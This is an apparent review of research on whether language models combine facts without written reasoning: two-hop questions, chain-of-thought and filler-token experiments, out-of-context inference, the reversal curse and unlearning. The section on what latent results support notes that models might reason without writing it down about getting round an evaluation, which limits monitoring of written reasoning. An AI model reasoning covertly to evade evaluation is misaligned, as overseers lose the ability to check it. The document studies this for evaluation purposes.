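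*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* compares nine ways of writing the combined statements. These are some of the results for a model with an architecture like Llama 3's:

| Combined statements in pretraining | Exposed group, two hops | Held-out group, single facts | Held-out group, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 92% | 2% |
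| Sentences that do not name the friend | 69% | 91% | 2% |
| Structured data that does not name the friend | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| All of the above kinds, plus structured data that names the friend | 78% | 87% | 1% |

In the fourth row, the model recalled 99% of the single facts about the held-out people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions, which require combining those facts. No way of writing the statements raised the two-hop score for this group above 2%, and neither did using a model six times as large. The model failed three-hop questions for both groups.

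The researchers conclude that latent multi-hop reasoning requires exposure to combined facts in pretraining, but their design does not quite establish this. Held-out people were friends only with other held-out people, so when the model failed a question, neither the person named in it nor the bridge had ever appeared in a combined statement. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had also never appeared in a combined statement, yet Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created her favourite language. The two studies suggest that the bridge must have appeared in combined statements, but that the person named in the question need not have.

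The high scores in the exposed group also call for caution, because the model may have remembered answers instead of combining facts. A statement that gives the birthday of X's friend without naming the friend already contains the answer to a two-hop question. The study suggests that the extra text taught associations tied to particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. This would also explain why sentences that named the friend did not help on their own.

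Changing the architecture might reduce the need for exposure, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues passed the text through the same layers twice, so that a bridge found on the first pass could reach the bottom layers on the second. Their model succeeded on all types of two-hop question. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a model with such a loop answered almost no questions whose bridge had appeared in no two-hop training example. This test may have been harder, because Zhang and colleagues withheld particular facts, so most of their bridges would still have appeared in other two-hop questions.

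Zhang and Chen got almost perfect results from a design that passes the bridge to the second loop as an ordinary input token, much as written reasoning would. But this worked only when they trained the model on answers alone. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers normally do, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts.

### Working out the bridge or skipping it

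Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the intermediate states of a small Llama 3 model and could detect the bridge in some tasks but not in others, such as giving the year of birth of a film's director. This casts doubt on the assumption made so far that a model which answers correctly must have gone through the bridge.

In 82% of the examples the model answered correctly, the intermediate answer was either clearly present or almost absent. This could differ even between questions with the same structure. When the model had to add 10 or 100 and then double the result, whether the intermediate sum was detectable depended on which number it added.

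How the model represents inputs and answers best predicted how much sign there was of the intermediate answer. For some tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick could get from the input's vector to the answer's vector by adding roughly the same shift every time. The better this worked, the less sign there was of the intermediate answer, and how well it worked accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. A model may be able to get from films to their directors' birth years this way because its vector for a film already reflects the film's era. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how a model could answer a two-hop question without remembering the particular answer or using the two facts.

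The route matters to an evaluator because a direct route may work on ordinary cases but fail on exceptions, such as a very young director. Models do sometimes take the longer route, though. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-hop reasoning and shortcuts for the same kind of question.

### Larger and newer models

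Most of these experiments used small models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* suggests that larger ones have improved a good deal. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of his two-hop questions right. Answering immediately, Claude Opus 4 got 17% and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%. On three-hop questions, Opus 4 got 5% and Gemini 3 Pro got 18%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Progress has not been steady, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

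Greenblatt also compared lookups that can happen at the same time with lookups that must happen in order. He first asked models to add two independent facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. With the question repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, which requires another lookup after the addition. Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, given filler tokens for both kinds of question, fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that can hardly explain such large drops. Models seem to have much more trouble with a lookup that depends on an earlier result than with recalling several facts at once.

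*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off, including recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. On questions built from real facts that each of these three models knew individually, they answered 37% to 64% correctly when the question took two hops, and at most 12% when it took four or more. Some of the correct two-hop answers may have come from shortcuts. *ImplicitHop* removed chains whose entities had a direct link in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but two names can appear together in many documents without having such a link. One of its examples asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, the same type of question that Khandelwal and Pavlick's model answered with no trace of the director.

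The same models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly when the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains. The second lookup is much easier when the fact is in the prompt. But Detkov and colleagues also gave the models random networks of 50 to 60 points, each written as a list of links. The models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts because the model must also rule out direct neighbours.

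Small models can struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each of them, and asked when one of these other people was born. The best models got about 50%, where guessing would give 33%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The contrast with the perfect scores in *ImplicitHop* suggests that size, further training or both make a large difference, so a failure in a small research model is poor evidence that a leading commercial model would fail too.

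### What a latent result supports

Suppose a model answers both single questions correctly, and answers the combined question when it can write out the steps but not when it has to answer immediately. The evaluator can conclude that the model did not combine these facts in one pass with this prompt, but not that it is unable to make the inference, because it did so in writing. The result also may not hold for other facts, since Llama 3 8B performed so differently on Showing and on Scala.

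This affects people who want to supervise models by reading their written reasoning, the concern that led Balesni and colleagues to run their experiments. A model's failure to combine obscure facts without writing out the steps is weak evidence that it would have to write down its reasoning about, say, how to get round an evaluation. The researchers warn that such reasoning may use facts that are in the prompt or that the model knows very well, and larger models easily combine facts in the prompt.

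If a model answers immediately and correctly, and the evaluator has excluded the kind of shortcuts that Yang and colleagues filtered out of their later test, the evaluator can conclude that the model sometimes makes such inferences without writing them down. An average of 20% is enough to support that conclusion, but not to attribute the capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, which requires reliable success.

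A correct answer does not show that the model used the two facts. To test this, an evaluator could change one of them, for example by teaching the model that a different person directed a certain film, and then ask for the year of the director's birth. If the model names the new director but still gives the previous director's birth year, it was not using the fact about who directed the film. The same problem can arise when someone updates a model's knowledge. Detkov and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who has just become president and already knows whom that person is married to, but cannot name the president's spouse.

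## What does written reasoning add to the score?

Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly all of Greenblatt's questions correctly when it could reason in writing first, but only a small fraction of the two-hop ones when it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps gives a model intermediate answers it can read back and more computation, and the model may also write down related facts that help it recall the one it needs. An evaluator can't tell from the size of the difference how much each of these contributed, but has to find out to know what the model can infer.

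### From one pass to many

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take in one forward pass, both in arithmetic and in two-hop questions. Take the problem ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, where "15 mod 7" means the remainder after dividing 15 by 7. The model can work out 1 + 3 = 4 and 15 mod 7 = 1 at the same time, since neither result depends on the other. But it needs both results before it can subtract, and it has to subtract before it can double the difference. To answer "6" immediately, it has to complete all these steps in one pass, which it can't do for a problem with too many dependent steps.

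If the model writes "4", "1" and "3" along the way, each pass can start from the results so far and only has to do a short step, just as writing "1989" splits the Taylor Swift question in two. A calculation with 20 dependent steps then needs more text but not a deeper network. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) reviews theoretical work that supports this explanation for problems that a network cannot solve by doing many steps in parallel.

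### From a prompting method to the default

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Their prompts contained worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, and the model then wrote out its own steps. Kojima and colleagues found that year that an instruction to think step by step could help even without examples. In the paper that defined the compositionality gap, Press and colleagues proposed a more structured method called self-ask. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. For the Taylor Swift question, it would write "When was Taylor Swift born?", answer "1989", and then write "Who won the literature prize in 1989?"

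With these methods, the evaluator had to ask for the reasoning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before answering by default. Their developers trained them to do this, largely by rewarding reasoning that ended in a correct answer. An evaluator can turn the reasoning off in some of these models but not in others.

Reasoning "on" and "off" also mean different things for different models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models in both settings. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, "on" was the developer's default, and "off" meant setting the reasoning effort or budget to zero. For GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, "on" meant a prompt that asked for a chain of thought. When two models gain different amounts from reasoning, the difference may therefore come partly from comparing trained reasoning with prompted reasoning.

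### Supplying the sub-questions

Self-ask works only if the model can find the right follow-up questions. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested what happens when the evaluator supplies them. They gave models a two-hop question and two documents, often in different languages. One question was what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a French one says that she was chief of protocol. Since both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them. The researchers discarded any question that the models could answer without one of the documents.

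Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, sometimes answered both sub-questions correctly but still got the combined question wrong. These cases made up 18% of its wrong answers when the question and both documents were in Chinese, the highest share, and only 5–11% when the languages differed, so mixing languages does not seem to cause this kind of failure. The 18% is a share of wrong answers, not a compositionality gap, so it does not show whether Gemma combines facts better than the models in earlier studies.

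Telling Gemma to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. Meng and colleagues then asked it the correct sub-questions one at a time, followed by the original question with its own answers included. On the failure cases, the average score, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 7.16% to 39.77%. Any change of prompt would probably have raised the score somewhat, because the researchers had selected questions that Gemma got wrong. But the sub-questions also raised scores on the full test, which suggests that Gemma often failed because it did not break the question down properly.

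39.77% is still surprisingly low, given that the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question. The word-overlap measure may explain part of this, since it penalises correct answers that are worded differently or written in the wrong language.

Meng and colleagues treat the method as a diagnostic, because a user who already had the right sub-questions would have done part of the reasoning herself. An evaluator who supplies the sub-questions can show that the model can follow the steps, but not that it can find them on its own.

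### Reasoning also helps models recall facts

Written reasoning can raise a two-hop score without improving the model's ability to combine facts, because it also improves recall of single facts. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether models had stored each one by checking whether they could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The test of recall required more. To count as recalling that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, a model had to reliably answer four questions, two that gave the band and two that gave the club. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. With it, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

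In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the name of the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. They then extracted the facts from the written reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This time the model answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of a similar length, it named the seventh king. The same pattern held across two sets of 1,000 questions, so writing down related facts seems to help a model retrieve the one it needs.

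Written reasoning can also mislead the model. In one of the two sets, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still correct less often, but the difference was much smaller.

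Suppose a model takes a two-hop test of 1,000 questions with no shortcuts available. With reasoning off, it can recall both facts for 600 questions and answers 400 of those correctly. With reasoning on, it can recall both facts for 800 and answers 700 correctly, so its score rises by 300. Better recall accounts for about 133 of that increase, because if the model had still combined facts correctly two thirds of the time, it would have answered about 533 questions correctly. An evaluator can work this out only if she tests the single facts with reasoning on as well as off, but many compare combined questions tested with reasoning on to single facts tested with reasoning off.

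### Extra computation without content

Written reasoning also gives a model more forward passes before it answers. To measure the effect of the extra passes alone, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, meaningless text such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The model processes each filler token through all its layers and can use the results in its answer. But the filler doesn't depend on what the model has worked out, so it can't carry intermediate results back to the first layer, and the model can do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

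According to Gekhman and colleagues, early studies found no benefit from filler, and later ones found that models could use it if developers trained them to. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 newer models without such training. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to answer immediately, either with no filler or right after filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 100. One task had 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, like the problem above but longer. The other had 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers.

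| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

GLM-5's small rise in arithmetic was not statistically significant. Among the models that Baherwani and colleagues could test cleanly, only the two Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash improved by more than two percentage points in arithmetic, while more improved in multiplication. The gains were small compared with those from real written reasoning on the same problems.

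To prevent written reasoning, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, with the filler and the word "Answer:", so that the model could only add a number. The interfaces of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow this. These models sometimes reasoned in writing despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded those replies. Since models tend to do this on harder problems, the remaining replies came from easier ones. With filler, Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its arithmetic replies. Its score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7%, but the higher figure covers only about a tenth of the problems.

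Opus 4.5 was tested both ways. It scored 67.4% when it wrote the numbers itself and replies with reasoning were discarded, and 57.0% with the prefilled answer. Selecting easier problems therefore added about ten points, nearly as much as the filler did.

Some results fit the idea that the models used the filler to work on the problem, but others don't. When the filler was the word "pause" repeated, Opus 4.5 improved to 52.5% in arithmetic if the filler came after the question, but scored 44.2% if it came before, when there was nothing yet to work on. With Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, filler raised the multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9% when the model had no solved examples. The score was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from drawing on the question or anything else before them, so that gain can't have come from computation on the question during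 the filler.

The choice of filler also affects the score. When the filler was a list of animals, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model wrote long outputs instead of following the short answer format. Someone who tried only that filler could mistake a formatting problem for an inability to multiply.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether filler text improves factual recall. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On the first set, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then began to fall.

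The paper concludes that recalled facts account for most of what reasoning adds, and filler for less. That conclusion rests on a measure that gives most weight to whether a model answers a question correctly at least once in many attempts, up to 100. Filler seems to contribute more on single attempts. A separate analysis in the paper reports accuracy with ordinary reasoning of 27.9% and 56.9%. If these figures are comparable with the others, filler alone provided about 77% and 87% of the gain.

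### Cutting the reasoning short

Another way to find out what the written reasoning contributes is to cut it short and make the model answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with three open reasoning models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They let each model write its full reasoning, then asked it for the answer with only the first part kept, from none of the reasoning to all of it in steps of 5% or 10%.

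A correct answer at the halfway point means little if the model had already written it down by then. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a latent reasoning score. Let *a*(*r*) be the share of problems the model gets right when it sees a fraction *r* of its reasoning, and let *g*(*r*) be the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible text. The score is

∫₀¹ *a*(*r*)(1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*.

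If a model gets 60% of problems right at the halfway point, and the answer is already visible in a third of those, that point contributes the remaining 40%. The score is the average of these contributions over the whole trace.

The smallest model scored 0.38 on grade-school maths problems in English and 0.03 on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The scores differ partly because the model got fewer AIME problems right at any point in the trace. We can adjust for that by dividing each score by the average accuracy over the trace, which was 0.52 for the easy problems and 0.10 for the hard ones. This gives the share of the model's accuracy that came from answers it had not yet written down, which was about 73% on the easy problems and 30% on the hard ones. The figures for the largest model are similar, at 71% and 33%, so the contrast remains after the adjustment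 but is less extreme than in the raw scores.

With no written reasoning, Liu and colleagues' largest model got only about 20% of the easy problems right at the first attempt in several languages, including English, and its accuracy rose steadily as it was given more of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues take the results on the easy problems to mean that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed, but that conclusion is too strong. A model that answers correctly from half its reasoning may have needed that half, because it could have used the intermediate results written there and done only the last step internally.

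Some of the answers given without reasoning also came from memory. The researchers took problems that a model had solved without reasoning, changed one number, and asked again. The smallest model still gave the old answer to 31% of the English problems in at least one of ten attempts. About a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer, so the true rate of memorisation is somewhat lower.

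*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, a model made to answer at the start of its reasoning usually gave the same answer it eventually reached. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, these forced answers matched the final ones at about the chance rate at first, and more often as the reasoning went on. The match rate measures when a model settles on its answer, not whether the answer is right. How easy a question is also depends on the model. The researchers could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers from its internal states almost as soon as the reasoning began. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, their predictions began near chance and improved sharply only in the second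 half of the reasoning.

### Does the text produce the inference or reveal it?

These experiments bear on a dispute about written reasoning. One view is that the model makes the inference by writing it down and would not have made it otherwise. Another is that the model makes the inference internally and writes it down afterwards, sometimes much later.

The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond and AIME fits the first reading. So does the finding that several fine-tuned models could combine two invented facts only when they could write out the steps. The early answers on MMLU fit the second reading, as do those of Nemotron-32B, another model that Liu and colleagues tested, which often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then continued. Meng and colleagues found that Gemma failed the first sub-question in up to 33% of the mixed-language questions it answered correctly,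 as if it could give the position the actress held but not her name. The document naming the actress still influenced the answer, so Gemma was probably using the information without being able to state it when asked.

Wang adds the possibility that most of the gain comes from extra computation, whether or not it takes the form of readable text. He argues that most experiments can't separate the three explanations, because asking for a chain of thought changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation at once. His proposed design changes the text and the internal states separately, pairs each change with a control that uses the same amount of computation, and adds a condition with extra computation only.

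He concludes that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in the internal states. His own experiments give this limited support. With equal compute, methods that act on internal states did best on grade-school maths, by 1.9 percentage points. Extra sampling and search did best on harder maths, by 3.4 points, and written steps did best on questions about several documents, by 2.3 points. But the test with several documents favoured written steps, because the model could succeed only by producing a visible plan. Overall, the results support an answer that depends on the task more strongly than they support a single default explanation.

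Filler also only partly tests the computation explanation, because it adds parallel computation but not the additional sequential computation that written steps allow. When a model does worse with filler than with real reasoning, the reason could be that filler lacks the meaning of the reasoning text, or that the model can't use it to feed a result back to the first layer.

Both readings seem to be right about different questions. If a model can answer immediately, it didn't need the written reasoning, however careful that reasoning looks. If it can't, and its answer improves only as the intermediate results appear, the text probably contributes to the answer. An evaluator could check this by editing a step, such as replacing "Shirley Temple" with another actress in the reasoning for the *Kiss and Tell* question, and seeing whether the final answer changes. A change would show that the model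 used the text, but not that it needed it, so she would also have to ask the question with reasoning off.

### What evaluators should report

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has the capability whether or not it needs to write out the steps. But a developer may turn reasoning off to save money, or tightly limit its length, and a single score with reasoning on won't be enough to predict how the model will perform. Evaluators should report scores on the same questions with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and at several stated lengths in between.

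An evaluator who reports a score with reasoning off should say whether she set a budget of zero, prefilled the answer or only gave an instruction. She should also say how many replies contained reasoning anyway and how she handled them. Counting those replies as wrong, as Greenblatt did, can make the score too low, and discarding them can make it too high. To claim that the content of the reasoning steps changed the score, she also needs a score with filler of the same length, preferably of more than one kind. For multi-hop questions, she should give the single-fact scores in every setting.

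An evaluator should report reasoning lengths in tokens, because labels such as "high effort" mean different things at different companies. She should also say how she imposed those lengths. A model told that it has 500 tokens may go straight to the calculation, while the first 500 tokens of a long trace may only restate the problem. Cutting a trace short can therefore produce a lower score than announcing the limit in advance. The longest setting need not give the best score, as the decline after 2,048 tokens of filler shows. For agents that call tools over many turns, she should report the length of the reasoning before each answer separately from the total token budget.

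## Can models infer facts that their training data never state?

Most of the questions so far required the model to combine facts that its training documents stated, such as Taylor Swift's year of birth and the winner of the 1989 prize. A collection of documents can also imply a fact that none of them states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether models pick up such facts. The paper defines inductive out-of-context reasoning as inferring a hidden fact from many training documents and then using it with none of those documents in the prompt.

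The researchers were concerned about safety because a model might infer a dangerous fact about pathogens even after a developer had deleted every statement of it from the training data. The model could draw on what remains, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures.

### The unnamed city

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but this was not in the training data. One statement gave its distance to Sydney as 16,900 km, which on its own puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance to Santiago gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and the distance to a third city shows which point is correct.

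Treutlein and colleagues deliberately made the evidence indirect. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, added errors of up to 200 km and rounded the distances. Some statements gave a compass direction instead of a distance. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each place. However, every example came with an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities, which was a substantial hint.

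When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs. They could also use this knowledge to answer a question about food. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they put an average probability of 57% on the one commonly eaten in the hidden city, compared with 20% for guessing. They did both tasks without written reasoning.

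A model might say "Paris" only because Paris is famous. To check this, the researchers measured how often the models named each city when asked about any of the codes. A model that always said "Paris" would do no better on City 50337 than this baseline. For multiple-choice questions, they used the original model as the baseline. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

Four other tasks had the same design but different kinds of hidden fact:

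| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of four coins | Each coin's bias | Detected which way a coin leaned, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | An input and output of one of 19 functions | The rule, such as x + 14 | Wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | Better than the baseline, but poor |
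| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

In one of the coin questions, the models had learned a difference that their answers alone did not show. Half of them had trained on coins with a bias of 0.7 and half on coins with a bias of 0.8. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked, every model preferred 0.8, so half of them were wrong. But the models that had trained on 0.8 put more probability on that answer than the others did. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on.

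GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They left out Functions because of the cost. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage there was in stating or using the hidden fact.

Even so, the results were unreliable. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore chose large, famous cities, so the 56% comes from favourable cases. In the mixture task, models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but often could not identify the two functions behind them. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which is a reason to repeat the tests on newer models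 before relying on that conclusion.

Pasting documents into the prompt is much cheaper than fine-tuning a model on them, but it worked badly as a way to find out what the model would infer from them. With up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on cities, coins or parity. This comparison is weak evidence about what a reasoning model could infer from the same prompt, because a model that can write out its reasoning could try to do the geometry.

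### From a chatbot's replies to its name

Abduction is inference from an observation to its best explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn on a dry day may infer that a sprinkler has been on. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can do this when they know the possible explanations only from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any sample replies. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked for its name.

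GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It also did so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the replies added about 35 percentage points. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. The one success is fairly weak evidence, because GPT-4o already gave that name about half the time. Imran and colleagues note that "Pangolin" takes fewer tokens to write than the other names. However, the name's length doesn't explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour.

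In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl, over seven rounds of data in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A model that had already learned the descriptions began 50% of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model that had not learned them took all seven. If the first model learned faster because it had recognised Axolotl's behaviour, we would expect it to call itself Axolotl more and more often. It did for two rounds, but then its use of the name mostly declined, and by the sixth round it used the name less than before the training began. It may have been forgetting the descriptions as it learned the behaviour. The descriptions clearly helped, but it is unclear whether they helped because the model made an inference about Axolotl.

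### Relations, and the reversal curse

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could draw conclusions that follow with certainty from facts learned in training. For example, a model learned that *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then had to judge whether *a* < *c*. They ran similar tests for equality and inclusion. To teach the facts, they changed only the input vectors that represent the new symbols. The models mostly did better than chance. An evaluator could recover the right answer by asking a question in several wordings, but the models did not answer every question correctly.

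According to their analysis, the main reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. For example, training could place *b* further along some scale than *a*, and *c* further along than *b*. That would also place *c* further along than *a*, so the model would only have to compare the positions of *a* and *c*, without going through *b*.

The best-known failure involves an even simpler inference. If the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on a fact in one order fail to learn it in the other. Their test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), used fictitious celebrities with randomly paired names and descriptions. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities and the description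 first for others.

Training helps explain this, because language models usually learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The sentence about "Abyssal Melodies" teaches a model to produce "Uriah Hawthorne" after the description, but doesn't train it to produce the description after the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM models, which learn partly by filling gaps using the text on both sides, are less prone to the problem.

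More training data alone does not seem to fix the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it persists after training on trillions of tokens. The paper attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so a model may see many facts in only one order. The researchers also trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions.

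These remedies show that developers can reduce the problem, but not that today's leading models have overcome it. In 2025, Shaki and colleagues included symmetry, a kind of reversal, in their tests, and models mostly beat chance there too. Judging whether *b* = *a* is easier, though, because the question contains both symbols. To say what Uriah Hawthorne composed, a model has to produce a title that isn't in the question.

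In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained to give a function's output for an input could also work out the input from an output, which seems to be an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this worked because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert functions. Models had no such prior knowledge connecting Uriah Hawthorne with "Abyssal Melodies".

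### Does it count as reasoning?

A sceptic could accept all the results about City 50337 and still deny that the model reasoned. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had an internal representation of Paris and a rough idea of its distance from other cities. Each training example adjusted the model to predict distances from City 50337 slightly better, and linking "City 50337" to the representation of Paris is an efficient way to get all the distances right. With that link, the model can answer questions about City 50337's food as it already could about Paris. On this view, the model generalised as it would in any training, without drawing a conclusion from evidence.

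This is plausibly what happened. Evans would still call it out-of-context reasoning, since he allows that some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. But the sceptic's account doesn't fully explain why models that had learned the mixture of functions well enough to predict it almost perfectly still often failed to say which functions it contained.

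The choice of word mainly affects how well we should expect models to do on harder problems. If training just links new names to things a model can already represent, the model should do well with Paris, or with a rule such as x + 883, whose parts are familiar. It should do much worse when the conclusion is new to it or depends on several other hidden conclusions. If models can chain such inferences, filtering the training data offers less protection.

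In Imran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o might infer Pangolin's description from the German replies and then its name from the description. Alternatively, training might have made the representations of the name and the description so similar that German text activates both. To test which is happening, they suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model's name is that of an amphibian, as "Axolotl" is. A model would need more than an association between replies and a name to answer these questions correctly.

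The dispute matters less to an evaluator who wants to know whether people can get a fact from a model, because a model that answers "Paris" has revealed the city whether or not it reasoned.

### Facts that developers have removed

Developers can filter a fact out of the training data or use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose a fact. After filtering, asking the model for the fact fairly tests whether it inferred the fact during training, although the coin example shows that this test can miss partial knowledge. After unlearning, a failure to answer is only weak evidence that the model can't work the fact out, because it was trained not to give that answer.

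Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. If the model still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, anyone who asks it about Arthur's children can infer the removed fact. Researchers call it deep unlearning when a developer also removes enough related facts that nobody can derive that fact from what is left.

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested this with 100 invented people, 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their lives. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. A set of 48 rules defined which facts followed from others. For example, if Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child.

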